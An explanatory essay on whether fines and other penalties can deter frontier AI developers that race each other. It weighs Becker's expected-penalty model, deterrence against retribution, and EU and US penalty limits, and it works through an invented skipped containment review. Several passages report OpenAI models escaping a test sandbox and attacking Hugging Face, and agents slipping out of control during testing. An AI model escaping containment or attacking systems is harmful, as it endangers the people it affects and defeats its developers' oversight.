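# Can penalties deter AI developers who are racing each other?

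## How a penalty is meant to change a developer's decision

A penalty is a sanction that a court or regulator imposes for breaking a rule: a fine, damages beyond what would compensate the victims, an order to stop, or a criminal conviction. Governments have begun to aim penalties at frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. These companies compete to release the strongest model first, and safety work slows them down. A penalty is meant to make a developer lose more than it gains by skipping that work. Economists call preventing breaches in this way deterrence. Retribution, punishing a wrongdoer because the wrong deserves it, is a separate reason for penalties and applies whether or not they change anyone's later behaviour. People disagree about whether deterrence can work on a company for which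 a lead over its rivals may be worth more than any fine.

### The decisions at stake

Most of the decisions are about time, such as how long to test a new model before it goes on sale and when to release it. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) say that a responsible company should test safety and security while it builds a system, and should be willing to delay release until it has established that the system poses no risk to the public.

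Developers also have to decide how to contain a model during testing. They test dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computers, in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep the model off the open internet. A secure sandbox takes longer to build and check than a flawed one. In July 2026 OpenAI models escaped from a sandbox and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and on 16 November California sued OpenAI over the attack. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment. He blames a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit appears to single the company out over a problem that every major laboratory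 has identified, and pointed to its published technical reports and the safeguards it has since strengthened, as the Associated Press reported in *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has ruled on the allegations.

A penalty can also affect whether a developer reports an incident at all. The California complaint cites more than 80 occasions on which OpenAI lost control of AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) during testing. That count came from OpenAI itself, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. Reporting an incident may give the authorities evidence against a developer they might otherwise never have contacted.

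### The kinds of sanction and who imposes them

A civil fine is money a company pays to the state for breaking a rule, without a criminal charge. In Europe, the regulator often sets the fine directly. Anadolu Agency's *Major fines, lawsuits against Big Tech over AI and data practices* lists fines against Google including €890 million from the European Commission under the EU's Digital Markets Act and €250 million from the French competition authority over its use of news publishers' content. In the United States, an attorney general or an agency more often has to ask a court to impose the fine. California has a statute written for the AI industry, SB 53. The law firm Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025) describes it as the first in the country to regulate frontier developers. The office of California Attorney General Rob Bonta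 has announced plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists" to help enforce the state's AI laws.

People harmed by a company can sue it in a civil court for damages, which are meant mainly to compensate them. Only the part above the victims' loss, which American lawyers call punitive damages, is a penalty in the strict sense, though a company weighing a risk will count both. Many such suits end in a settlement. For example, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors who accused it of downloading pirated books to train its models. A federal court approved the deal, and Anthropic admitted no wrongdoing.

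An injunction is a court order to do something or stop doing it, and a company that disobeys one faces further punishment. For a frontier developer, it could be a suspension order, which temporarily stops the training, release or sale of a model. To secure a criminal conviction, a prosecutor must bring a charge and prove it beyond reasonable doubt. The judge can then fine the company or send an individual defendant to prison.

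One case can combine several of these. In its suit against OpenAI, California seeks injunctions, a civil penalty for each violation, the return of money or property the company acquired through unfair competition, and disgorgement, which is an order to hand over the profit made from the breach. The European fines and the authors' settlement concerned competition, publishers' rights and copyright, so they are only indirect evidence of what a penalty for skipping a safety step would do.

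### Becker's sum

The usual account of how a penalty affects a company's decisions comes from the economist Gary Becker. In *Crime and Punishment* (1968, reprinted 1974), he treated crime as a choice like any other, without relying on theories that trace it to inherited traits or psychological defects. A person commits an offence if he expects to gain more from it than from using his time and resources in other ways. Becker meant this to cover all violations, including white-collar ones, and Polinsky and Shavell explicitly apply the same reasoning to firms in *Public Enforcement of Law* (1998).

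Take a company that is thinking of breaking a rule. Let Y be what it gains from the breach, compared with obeying. Let p be the detection probability, the chance that someone finds the breach and that a penalty follows, and let f be the penalty. If no penalty follows, which has a chance of 1 − p, the company keeps Y. If one does, the company has Y − f left. Weighting the two outcomes by their chances gives

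p(Y − f) + (1 − p)Y = Y − pf

and so the breach pays whenever

Y > p × f.

The right-hand side is the expected penalty, which is the chance of punishment multiplied by its size. *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (Stigler 1974) gives an example in which a one-in-ten chance of conviction and a $1,000 fine make an expected punishment of $100. On average, an offender would then lose from an offence worth $80 to them and gain from one worth $150. Different combinations of chance and fine can produce the same expected penalty. Polinsky and Shavell point out that a $4,000 fine with a 25 percent chance of detection and a $10,000 fine with a 10 percent chance both make an expected fine of $1,000.

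The inequality above assumes a company that cares only about the average result. Becker's own formula applies a utility function to each outcome, to allow for people who dislike or enjoy risk. A company that dislikes risk is easier to deter than the inequality implies, and one that likes risk is harder to deter. A developer that has staked everything on coming first may well like risk, but that is a guess. The penalty f also has to include more than fines. Becker converts every punishment into its monetary equivalent for the offender, so if a court order holds a model back for three months, f includes what those months were worth to the developer.

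Becker's approach predicts that offences become rarer as p or f rises. He denied that it assumes perfect knowledge or very fast calculation, so executives need not do the arithmetic. It does treat the company as if only gains and costs affected its decisions. Askell and colleagues make the same assumption about AI companies, as a kind of worst case. They say they do not find it plausible, because people who care about the effects of their products run these companies and work in them.

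### Deterring the punished firm and deterring the others

A company pays a fine after the breach is over, so the payment can only affect later decisions. Individual deterrence is the effect on the company that paid. Its managers have learned that the authorities do detect such breaches and how large the fines are, so they may raise their estimates of p or f for the next decision. General deterrence is the effect on everyone else, who can revise their estimates without having paid anything.

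Olson (2026), in *Meta's $42B in penalties is a warning to AI*, treats the recent penalties on Meta as general deterrence, meaning that they should also discourage other companies. Olson argues that AI companies should take notice because they lack the legal protections that shielded web platforms for decades. Individual deterrence, the effect on the penalized company itself, appears to have been weak in Apple's case. City AM's *Billion-dollar regulatory fines fail to dent Big Tech* reports that the European Union fined Apple €500 million in April 2025 over its App Store rules, and that Apple continued similar conduct later that year. The fine may still have deterred other companies, but Apple's conduct can't show whether it did. Among frontier developers, a penalty could well affect the others more than the company penalized, because there are few of them and they watch each other closely.

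### What competition adds to the gain

In a race, Y depends on what rivals do. Askell and colleagues write that coming first can bring patents, customers who find it costly to switch, and early access to scarce hardware, data and researchers. They argue that if one company speeds up by spending less on safety, its expected place in the race improves and everyone else's gets worse, which gives the others a reason to cut their own safety spending.

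Even without competitors, a developer that skipped a safety step would save on salaries and computing time and start selling earlier. The rest of the gain is competitive. By skipping or shortening the step, a developer can pull ahead of careful rivals or avoid falling behind those that have already cut corners. A penalty that was large enough when every developer took care can become too small because the others have stopped doing so, even if the law hasn't changed.

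The market does not correct this by itself, at least for the worst risks. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a paper on insuring frontier AI, argues that work on rare catastrophes gives a developer no clear or reliable competitive advantage. A developer also bears only part of the danger that its speed creates, and in the model of *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), each laboratory counts only its own share of the hazard it adds.

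The value of being first is less certain than talk of a race implies. Askell and colleagues concede that late entrants often do better, because they can learn from the leader's research and act with more knowledge of the market and the rules. But Y uses the developer's own estimate of that value, and the insurance paper finds that key decision-makers appear to believe that moving first is an advantage.

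Developers also appear to see the problem. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) recounts that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower development of AI capabilities in September 2026, and that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support. But the industry's latest response is voluntary and sets no penalties, according to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. A laboratory that slows down alone still risks losing its lead.

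In an invented case, the review example, a frontier developer has a turnover of $20 billion a year and assets of $30 billion. The rules require a six-week containment review, a check that a new model cannot escape from its test environment. The developer's rival carries out the review on its own model. The developer skips it, releases earlier, and ends up $500 million better off than if it had complied, before any penalty. Under Becker's approach, its managers ask whether $500 million is more than the penalty multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. The turnover and assets are not part of that comparison, although they may limit how large a fine the law allows and how much the company could pay.

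### The whole prize and the gain from one skipped step

Sceptics argue that leadership in AI is worth far more than any penalty a legislature would plausibly enact, so a rational developer will pay and carry on. Their evidence comes mostly from older technology companies. *As Tech Giants Weigh AI Decisions That Could Harm Users*, by the campaign group Digital Citizens Alliance, likens a $500 million penalty for Google to a $71 speeding ticket for someone who earns $50,000 a year. Gulf News' *Why billion-dollar fines may not dent Google's dominance* puts Google's €890 million fine at about a day and a half of the company's profit, and observes that Google remains remarkably strong in many of its core businesses despite EU fines totalling nearly €12 billion.

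City AM reports that Proton, a privacy company that competes with Google in email, calculated that Alphabet, Apple, Meta and Amazon could have paid all their 2025 fines, $7.8 billion in total, from 28 days' free cash flow. The cash-flow figures in the same article suggest about two weeks, which would strengthen the sceptic's case. The burden was uneven, though, because Amazon's $2.5 billion in fines was almost a quarter of its free cash flow for the year. Some penalties are also much larger, such as Meta's $42 billion.

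Defenders of penalties reply that all these comparisons are the wrong ones. Becker's offender compares the offence with what he could do instead, and a developer who could skip a safety step could instead carry it out and stay in business. Polinsky and Shavell give an example with the same structure, in which a precaution costs $700 and would prevent $1,000 of harm, and the chance of detection is 25 percent. The expected fine has to exceed $700 for the offender to take the precaution, so any fine above $2,800 is enough. The offender's total wealth doesn't matter, provided that he can pay the fine.

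The speeding ticket supports the defender's point. Whether $71 stops a driver from speeding depends on how much he values the few minutes saved and how likely the police are to catch him, and his salary is a poor guide to either. In the review example, the developer that complies gives up $500 million but still has its model, its customers and its place in the market six weeks later, so a penalty has to outweigh the $500 million. Gulf News similarly says that whether Google changes how its search engine ranks competing services matters more than the fine, and that fines can influence such decisions even if they don't reduce Google's dominance.

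The sceptic still has an answer, because in a race some of the prize can find its way into the gain from a single step. Roughly,

gain from the step = money saved or earned sooner + (rise in the chance of winning × value of winning).

If winning were worth $100 billion (an invented figure), raising the chance of winning by half a percentage point would be worth $500 million, as much as the whole gain in the review example. Raising it by ten points would be worth $10 billion. The two sides can agree on Becker's inequality and still disagree about this one term, how much a few weeks change the chance of winning.

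How much a six-week delay matters to a company depends partly on the kind of race it is in. Askell and colleagues think that AI development may have no finishing line, in which case a company that loses six weeks might be able to make up the time. They also consider the possibility of one company suddenly leaping years ahead of the next, and expect that market forces and liability law would then do little to encourage safety. An executive who expects such a leap will put a very high value on six weeks, even if the leap never comes.

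## Choosing the aim: deterrence or retribution

Becker's inequality gives the size of penalty that would stop a breach. Someone whose aim is retribution will often choose a different one.

### Bentham, Kant and a compromise

The case for deterrence goes back to the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who held that prevention justifies punishment and that people will not commit an offence if they expect more pain than pleasure from it. Becker expressed the same idea in monetary terms. On the deterrence view, a punishment is itself a harm, so it has to bring some benefit. Carlsmith, Darley and Robinson explain in *Why Do We Punish?* (2002) that a punishment aimed at deterrence should be just severe enough to prevent future offences, and that a secret punishment is useless for general deterrence because nobody else can learn from it.

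Immanuel Kant, Bentham's contemporary, argued that a court may never punish someone merely as a means to some other good, and that the punishment should be in proportion to the offender's "internal wickedness". His followers, called retributivists or desert theorists, therefore look back at how serious the wrong was and how far the offender was to blame. *Social Psychological Processes Underlying Attitudes Toward Legal Punishment* describes a revival of this view in the 1970s, when writers on prisons such as Norval Morris and Andrew von Hirsch urged courts to base sentences on "just deserts", after almost a century of emphasis on isolating and reforming offenders.

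Critics see retribution as revenge. Justice Thurgood Marshall of the US Supreme Court equated the two in a death-penalty case, and Walker Wilson (2020), in *Retribution*, traces retributive ideals to anger and blame. A desert theorist can reply that revenge has no natural limit, but retribution must be proportionate, so a court may not punish a small wrong heavily, however angry the public is.

The philosopher John Rawls tried to reconcile deterrence and retribution. As Thomas recounts in *Making Sense of Corporate Criminals*, Rawls separated the reason for having a practice of punishment, which is to prevent harm, from the reason for punishing a particular person, which is that she committed the offence. Without the second reason, a state could convict an innocent person whenever that would frighten others into obeying. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart proposed a similar division, in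 which prevention is the general aim and desert limits whom the state may punish and how severely. Under Hart's scheme, a legislature could create a fine to deter developers from skipping containment reviews, but a court couldn't impose a fine far out of proportion to the breach.

### Paying for the breaches nobody finds

Suppose the authorities find only one skipped review in ten. The hypothetical developer in the review example gains $500 million by skipping its review, so the fine has to exceed $5 billion to deter it. If the authorities found every skipped review, a fine above $500 million would be enough, even though the developer does the same thing in both cases. A desert theorist objects that the extra $4.5 billion punishes the company that was caught for the violations of companies that were not. Carlsmith and colleagues mention that eighteenth-century Britain hanged paupers for petty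 theft, a punishment probably explained better by the low chance of catching a thief than by the harm done.

Defenders of the larger fine reply that the law announces it in advance, so a developer that skips the review and gets caught took a risk at known odds and can't complain of being singled out. That is a good answer to a charge of unfair surprise, but it doesn't show that the fine is proportionate to the wrong, because a state could also have announced the hangings in advance.

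When detection is certain, a retributivist may want a larger penalty than deterrence requires. *Do People Want Optimal Deterrence?* (Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman, 1999) describes a rule that Polinsky and Shavell proposed for punitive damages. Under this rule, if victims are certain to sue and win, the court should add no punitive damages, because compensation already makes the company bear the whole harm. If only half of victims would win, the court should double the payment. A retributivist would punish a grossly reckless company in either case.

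The two aims also diverge when a developer can't afford a penalty large enough to deter it. With a one-in-a-hundred chance of detection, the fine in the review example would have to exceed $50 billion, but the developer owns only $30 billion. A follower of Bentham would see little point in fining it for this breach and would work on detection or on stopping the model's release instead. He would probably keep the fine in the statute, since it may still deter less profitable breaches. A retributivist would fine the developer anyway, because it did wrong. So even if sceptics showed that fines never deter a company in a race, they would still have to answer people who want fines as retribution.

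### How people punish when researchers ask them

Carlsmith and colleagues tested which aim ordinary people follow when they choose a punishment. In their first study, 336 Princeton students read about a crime and rated how severely it should be punished, on a scale from 1 to 7. The researchers varied how much punishment the offender deserved. For example, some students read about a man who embezzled from his employer, and others about one who illegally dumped toxic waste to increase his profits. The researchers also varied a factor that should matter only for deterrence, usually how hard the crime was to detect. The average rating rose from 4.1 for the less deserving offender to 5.4 for the more deserving one. The deterrence factor made almost no difference, with averages of about 4.7 and 4.8.

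The second study, with 329 students, used stronger contrasts. The students noticed how hard the crime was to detect (they rated the difficulty 5.6 in one version and 2.8 in the other) but ignored it in sentencing. The researchers asked 96 of them to sentence again, once as a desert theorist and once as a deterrence theorist. The desert sentences averaged 3.7, nearly the same as the students' first answers of 3.8. The deterrence sentences averaged 4.8 whether the crime was easy or hard to detect, so the students seem to have understood deterrence simply as harsher punishment.

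In a third study, 351 students wanted a company to spend more on preventing future embezzlement than on catching the culprit, but the sentences they chose again depended on what the offender deserved. *On Justifying Punishment* (Carlsmith, 2008) found a similar split in nationally representative samples, where people supported deterrence-based laws in the abstract but rejected their consequences.

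The Princeton students judged individual offenders, while Schkade and colleagues asked 699 jury-eligible people from Phoenix, Arizona, about companies. Each read three injury cases against a company with annual profits of about $150 million, in which a jury had already awarded the victim $200,000 in compensation. In one, a drug manufacturer had knowingly put a "childproof" label on a cap that did not meet the federal standard, and a five-year-old took an overdose. The researchers told participants how often a company in such a situation ends up paying, and asked how much this one should pay in punitive damages. Under Polinsky and Shavell's rule, the total payment should be the harm divided by the chance that the company has to pay, which gives the middle column below.

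| Chance that the company pays | Punitive damages under the rule | Typical award in the study |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | $19.8 million | $894,000 |
| 1 in 10 | $1.8 million | $973,000 |
| 1 in 5 | $0.8 million | $1,012,000 |

The typical awards are averages on a logarithmic scale, which keeps a few enormous awards from dominating. The small differences between them were not statistically significant, and their direction was opposite to what deterrence calls for.

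Participants might have cared about deterrence without seeing how the chance of detection affects it. So the researchers put the question directly to 84 law students at the University of Chicago, where first-year courses teach deterrence theory. Seventy-five percent rejected a plan to raise tax penalties in Utah to make up for a shortage of tax inspectors. In another case, a judge struck out $300,000 in punitive damages against a recklessly unsafe employer because the injured worker was certain to receive compensation anyway. About 84 percent disagreed.

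These results have weaknesses. The tax question treated the residents of two states unequally, and the researchers concede that this, or dislike of the tax authority, may have put some students off. Exxon paid for the Phoenix study, and large companies that may face punitive damages have an interest in evidence that jurors set them badly, though the researchers say Exxon is not responsible for their analysis. Still, two groups of researchers using different methods got much the same answer. In *The Outrage Heuristic* (2025), Sunstein still calls people "intuitive retributivists", whose outrage at an act predicts how much they want to punish it.

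People's tendency to punish by desert affects which penalties will work, whether or not it is right. An American jury may ignore an instruction to multiply damages, and Schkade and colleagues suggest that a government seeking deterrence could shift the decision from juries to agencies. Robinson (2007), in *How Psychology is Changing the Punishment Theory Debate*, suggests that desert might itself be the most effective principle for controlling crime, and Carlsmith and colleagues say that people obey the law more willingly when they think it treats people fairly. It is uncertain whether this also holds for the board of a frontier developer.

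### Whether a company can deserve punishment

The people in Phoenix seemed to have no difficulty punishing a company. Philosophers disagree about whether a company can deserve punishment. Becker's followers don't need to answer this question, because a fine may change a company's behaviour whether or not the company has moral standing.

The modern debate usually starts with Peter French. According to Thomas, French argued that the internal structures of a well-designed company produce attitudes and actions that can't be reduced to those of its members. Christian List and Philip Pettit later described companies as agents that can reason and deliberate. Pettit adds that blaming only individuals often leaves a shortfall in responsibility, because employees may be blamelessly ignorant of how their work will affect what the company does. At a frontier developer, one team might build the test environment,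 another choose which model to run in it, and the executives set the release date. If the model escaped, each could have acted reasonably on what they knew, and on Pettit's view the company could still be to blame. Pettit also warns that if nobody could hold companies responsible, people would set them up to do harm through them.

Bhargava and Velasquez (2019), in *Is Corporate Responsibility Relevant to Artificial Intelligence Responsibility?*, reject these arguments. They say that a bad outcome doesn't create a fixed amount of blame that someone has to bear, and that people who set up a company to do harm are responsible for setting it up. They think a company has an excuse when its employees are to blame for what it did, because it can act only through its members and could not have refused to do what they decided. Bhargava and Velasquez compare the company to a person who cannot help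 committing a crime because an evil neuroscientist has altered his brain.

The comparison assumes that a company is separate from its members and that they control it from outside. But a company's release schedule, bonuses and rules about who can stop a launch influence what its employees decide, and often remain after those employees leave, which gives French's side a good reply. Velasquez's other objections are harder to answer. Punishing a company hurts people who had no part in the wrong, such as its cleaners, while those who did take part may escape punishment. The philosopher John Hasnas, whom Bhargava and Velasquez cite, accepts that collective punishment deters but calls it unjust.

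Thomas prefers a third approach, which he calls political and which bases corporate punishment on what the state owes to people. Drawing on the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, he argues that victims may lose respect for the law if the state never acknowledges that they were wronged, and that the state can acknowledge this only by condemning whoever wronged them. He adds that companies already have the benefits of legal personhood, so exempting them from criminal law would be unfair to everyone else. The legal scholar Albert Alschuler is unconvinced, and compares convicting a company to the ancient practice of punishing the wheel of a cart that had run someone over. Thomas, however, requires that a company be able to change what it does in response to a law, which a cart wheel can't do.

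This debate affects whether the $5 billion fine could be unjust to the company. Thomas says that if a company is not a moral agent, it doesn't seem to be a moral patient either, meaning something whose treatment matters for its own sake. In that case, a disproportionate fine would not be unjust to the company itself, and a desert theorist could object only on behalf of its shareholders and employees.

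### Whether pressure from rivals excuses a breach

A developer that skipped a safety step might argue that its rivals left it no choice. According to Thomas, Scanlon thinks it is fair to condemn an offender only if they had a "fair opportunity to avoid" the harm. Scanlon was not writing about competition, but his test applies here. In the review example, the developer had such an opportunity, since its rival carried out the same review. Complying would have cost the developer $500 million, but it was still able to comply. A developer on the edge of bankruptcy would have a more sympathetic case, though it too could have delayed the release.

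The plea may work better as mitigation, depending on the motive. In one version of the first experiment by Carlsmith and colleagues, students gave an embezzler an average punishment rating of 4.5 if the money went to a lavish life and gambling debts, and 3.7 if it went to underpaid factory workers overseas. A developer might say that it cut corners to keep a less careful company from building the most powerful models first. If that were true, a retributivist might accept a lower penalty. But every company in a race can say this, and a court would have trouble telling which of them were sincere.

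Rivalry can also make the wrong worse. The developer in the review example gained its lead at the expense of a company that obeyed the rules, and its speed gave others a reason to cut their own reviews. Someone who cares only about deterrence would also raise the penalty, because a fiercer race increases the gain from skipping the review. The defence could therefore cite fierce competition as a reason for leniency, while the regulator could cite the same evidence as a reason for a larger fine.

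### Condemnation, restitution and incapacitation

Some people want a penalty to declare publicly that the conduct was wrong. Slabe (2026), in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, argues that damages can't do this because they only move money between two parties. After the July attack, Hugging Face formed a partnership with OpenAI to repair the damage and did not sue. Slabe thinks this was a rational choice for a smaller company, but that it left open whether the conduct was wrong. He proposes a new offence of failing to prevent serious harm by an AI system. A company could escape conviction by proving that it had taken reasonable precautions, because condemnation means less if careful companies are convicted along with careless ones.

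Restitution returns to the victims what the wrongdoer took from them. On its own it is a weak deterrent, because a company that has to give back its gain one time in ten still profits on average.

Incapacitation means preventing an offender from offending again, temporarily or permanently. Prison does this to a person, and a suspension order could do it to a developer, even one that no fine would deter. Like deterrence, though, incapacitation has little influence on what punishment people think is fitting. *Incapacitation and Just Deserts as Motives for Punishment* (Darley, Carlsmith and Robinson, 2000) reports experiments in which people gave harsher sentences for more serious offences, but not when the offender was more likely to do something similar again.

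### What the choice changes in practice

A regulator has to estimate what the developer gained and how likely it was to be caught to set a deterrent fine, but has to judge how dangerous the breach was and what the managers knew to set a deserved one. Suppose a second invented developer skipped the same review on an equally dangerous model but gained only $5 million. A fine one-hundredth the size of the first developer's would be enough to deter it, even though its wrongdoing was about as serious.

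Hart's compromise doesn't always produce a workable fine. Suppose that deterring the developer in the review example takes a fine of more than $5 billion, and that a court thinks it deserves at most $2 billion. No fine is then both large enough to deter and small enough to be deserved, so the regulator has to find more breaches to make a smaller fine work. If it found one in three, a fine just above $1.5 billion would deter the developer and stay within the court's limit.

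The aim also affects how to treat near misses, such as a skipped review after which nothing goes wrong. For deterrence, it makes sense to penalise the skipping itself. If a model escaped after only 1% of skipped reviews, and the law punished only escapes, a developer would face at most a 1% chance of a penalty each time it skipped one. Desert theorists can disagree about near misses, because a developer that skips a review and gets lucky is as much to blame as one whose model escapes, but does less harm. Schkade and colleagues report from their earlier work that harm increases people's wish to punish without increasing their outrage, so a jury would probably go easier on the lucky developer. Slabe's offence would not cover near misses, because it would apply only when the harm passed a threshold.

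A regulator that uses fines to deter breaches and wants developers to report their own must offer a large discount for reporting. Suppose the fine in the review example is $6 billion and the chance of detection is one in ten. Keeping quiet then costs the developer $600 million on average. If it can report the breach and pay $550 million instead, it saves money by reporting but still loses money by skipping the review. A retributivist may find a discount of more than 90 percent hard to accept. Carlsmith and colleagues note that remorse can reduce people's moral outrage, but a developer that reports to save money has shown no remorse.

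The last choice is whom to punish. Pettit defends blaming the whole company partly because this gives shareholders a reason to put checks on the board and the managers. If the aim is deterrence, that may be enough to justify punishing the company, even if the shareholders knew nothing about the skipped review. A retributivist who agrees with Velasquez would punish only the executive who cancelled the review, while one who agrees with Pettit could also punish the company.

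## Setting the amount against the gain from cutting safety

A deterrent fine has to exceed the developer's gain from cutting safety, which is the difference between what it earned after releasing early and what it would have earned by waiting. The developer's accounts show only the first figure, so anyone who sets a fine has to estimate the second, as do the managers who decide whether to skip a safety step.

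### Estimating what six weeks are worth

The developer in the review example has a turnover of $20 billion, or about $385 million a week. Most of that would come in anyway from models already on sale. The gain from cutting safety is the extra sales the new model brings, minus the cost of the computers that run it. If the new model adds $100 million a week and half of that is left after costs (these figures are invented too), six extra weeks are worth $300 million.

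That calculation assumes the developer loses the six weeks for good if it waits, for instance because a rival's better model will end its best sales on a date it can't influence. If it would sell the same model for just as long, but six weeks later, it loses little more than interest. The new model brings in an extra $2.6 billion in profit a year, and receiving a year's worth six weeks late costs about $30 million at an interest rate of 10 percent. So two people who agree on the sales figures can still differ by a factor of ten about the cost of the delay.

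The second gain is keeping customers who would otherwise sign up with the rival because they couldn't get the new model in time. If they would bring in $200 million of profit a year and stay away for eighteen months, keeping them is worth another $300 million. Records of how many customers left after rivals' earlier releases would help check such an estimate.

These two items give the developer an advantage of $600 million. It also saves $50 million in salaries and computing time by not doing the review. Against this, it expects to lose $150 million from accidents, which is the loss it would bear itself if the unreviewed model did damage, weighted by the chance of that happening. In millions of dollars,

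600 + 50 − 150 = 500.

The accident loss is probably the easiest of these figures for managers to get wrong, because they can persuade themselves that their model is safe. A developer that put this loss at zero would expect a gain of $650 million. The calculation also leaves out any lasting improvement in the developer's chance of winning the race. With the invented $100 billion prize used earlier, raising that chance by a tenth of a percentage point would add $100 million.

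Published revenue figures are only a rough guide to the gain from cutting safety. News reports about AI companies often give a run rate, usually the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve, and sometimes the figure comes from an unnamed source and the company hasn't confirmed it. Even a confirmed run rate covers the whole business, so it doesn't show how much one release added.

### What developers have written about their rivals

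Developers don't publish estimates of what a lead is worth to them, but two of them have safety policies that take their rivals' actions into account. In 2025, OpenAI announced a new version of its Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, and said it might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, then publicly acknowledge the adjustment, check that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause. The Decoder noted that the new framework followed reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4.

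Anthropic went further in February 2026. Its earlier policy had committed it to reducing the risks of its own models to acceptable levels whatever other developers did. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from stricter measures that it recommends for the whole industry and "cannot commit to following" alone. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, though it admits that this has not yet happened. It also adopted conditional commitments, under which it aims to follow the stricter measures if it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, still has an appendix on these commitments.

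GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* mentions a second justification for the change. Under the old policy, finding that a model had crossed a capability threshold would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to find this. A large penalty can create the same problem if it depends on the developer's own judgement of its model.

A company can also blame its rivals for a change it wanted for other reasons, and neither policy states what six weeks are worth in money. Still, both companies chose to say publicly that their safeguards depend partly on what competitors do. This awkward admission makes it hard to argue that competition plays no part in their safety decisions. A regulator that counted only the saved cost of the review would therefore set the fine too low. In the review example, it would count $50 million, a tenth of the true gain.

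### The largest penalties that enacted laws allow

The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission fine companies that provide general-purpose AI models. According to the European Commission's *Article 101*, the limit is 3 percent of worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the Commission must find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives 2 August 2026 as the date this power takes effect. The Act's higher limit of 7 percent applies to banned practices such as social scoring, which do not include skipping a containment review.

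SB 53, California's law on frontier AI developers, allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*). The state's older Unfair Competition Law, which covers businesses of every kind, allows up to $2,500 per violation (Counsel Stack, *California § 17206*). California is seeking $2,500 per violation in its suit against OpenAI, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026).

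New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 set the same maximum penalties, according to the New York State Senate's *Section 1427* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Both states triple the maximum after a first violation. Illinois also has a separate penalty of $1,000 a day for operating without a current disclosure statement, a form that names the developer's owners and contacts.

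The last column of the table assumes that each law covers the skipped review and that the authorities are certain to find and punish it.

| Law | Maximum penalty | What it takes to match a $500 million gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | One fine at 83% of the maximum |
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 500 violations |
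| California Unfair Competition Law | $2,500 per violation | 200,000 violations |
| New York RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | 168 violations |
| Illinois SB 315 | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | 168 violations |

Legislators in California and New York considered larger amounts. California cut SB 53's maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a State Assembly committee analysis. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that New York reduced its limits from $10 million and $30 million. Even under the old limits, matching the gain in the review example would have taken 50 violations in California and 18 in New York. When Illinois's governor signed SB 315, the state's attorney general, Kwame Raoul, said that "one could argue that $3 million is not enough"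 and called it a beginning step, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips.

All three state AI laws punish a large developer for not following its own published safety framework. The law prescribes the topics, but the developer writes the framework, so it can reduce its exposure by promising less. If the developer in the review example had never promised a six-week review, skipping one might not have been a violation. A clause like OpenAI's could have a similar effect if a developer put it in the framework that the law enforces. It would not help the developer in the review example, though, because its rival did carry out the review. Anthropic says it handles legal requirements such as SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk in separate documents, so its voluntary policy doesn't determine its obligations under that law.

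### The European maximum and the detection it needs

Three percent of $20 billion is $600 million, so with a detection probability of p the breach stops paying when

p × 600 > 500, which means p > 83%.

If the authorities found one skipped review in ten, the expected penalty would be $60 million, and the developer would still come out $440 million ahead on average. If they found half, it would be $200 million ahead.

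To deter a developer, a turnover-based fine needs a chance of detection equal to the gain as a share of turnover, divided by the fine's percentage of turnover. Here the gain is 2.5 percent of turnover and the fine is 3 percent, so the chance must be 83 percent. If the gain exceeded 3 percent of turnover, even certain detection would not deter the developer. The review example is close to that point. If the developer ignored the accident loss, it would expect to gain $650 million and would skip the review even if it were certain to pay the maximum fine. If it instead counted the extra tenth of a percentage point on its chance of winning, its gain would exactly equal the maximum fine.

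The result is just as sensitive in the other direction. If waiting only postponed the new model's sales, the first $300 million would shrink to $30 million, the total gain would be $230 million, and a chance of detection above 38 percent would be enough to deter the developer. A defender of the EU's limit could reasonably argue that many delays only postpone sales.

The 83 percent figure also depends on the Commission imposing the full 3 percent. Article 101 requires the Commission to consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, and to keep the fine proportionate. A first offence that hurt nobody would probably draw a smaller fine. If the fine were 1 percent of turnover, the developer would pay $200 million and keep $300 million even if detection were certain. The article also requires fines to be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive", so the Commission could argue that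 it should consider the gain as well. The developer can appeal to the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

### How courts count violations

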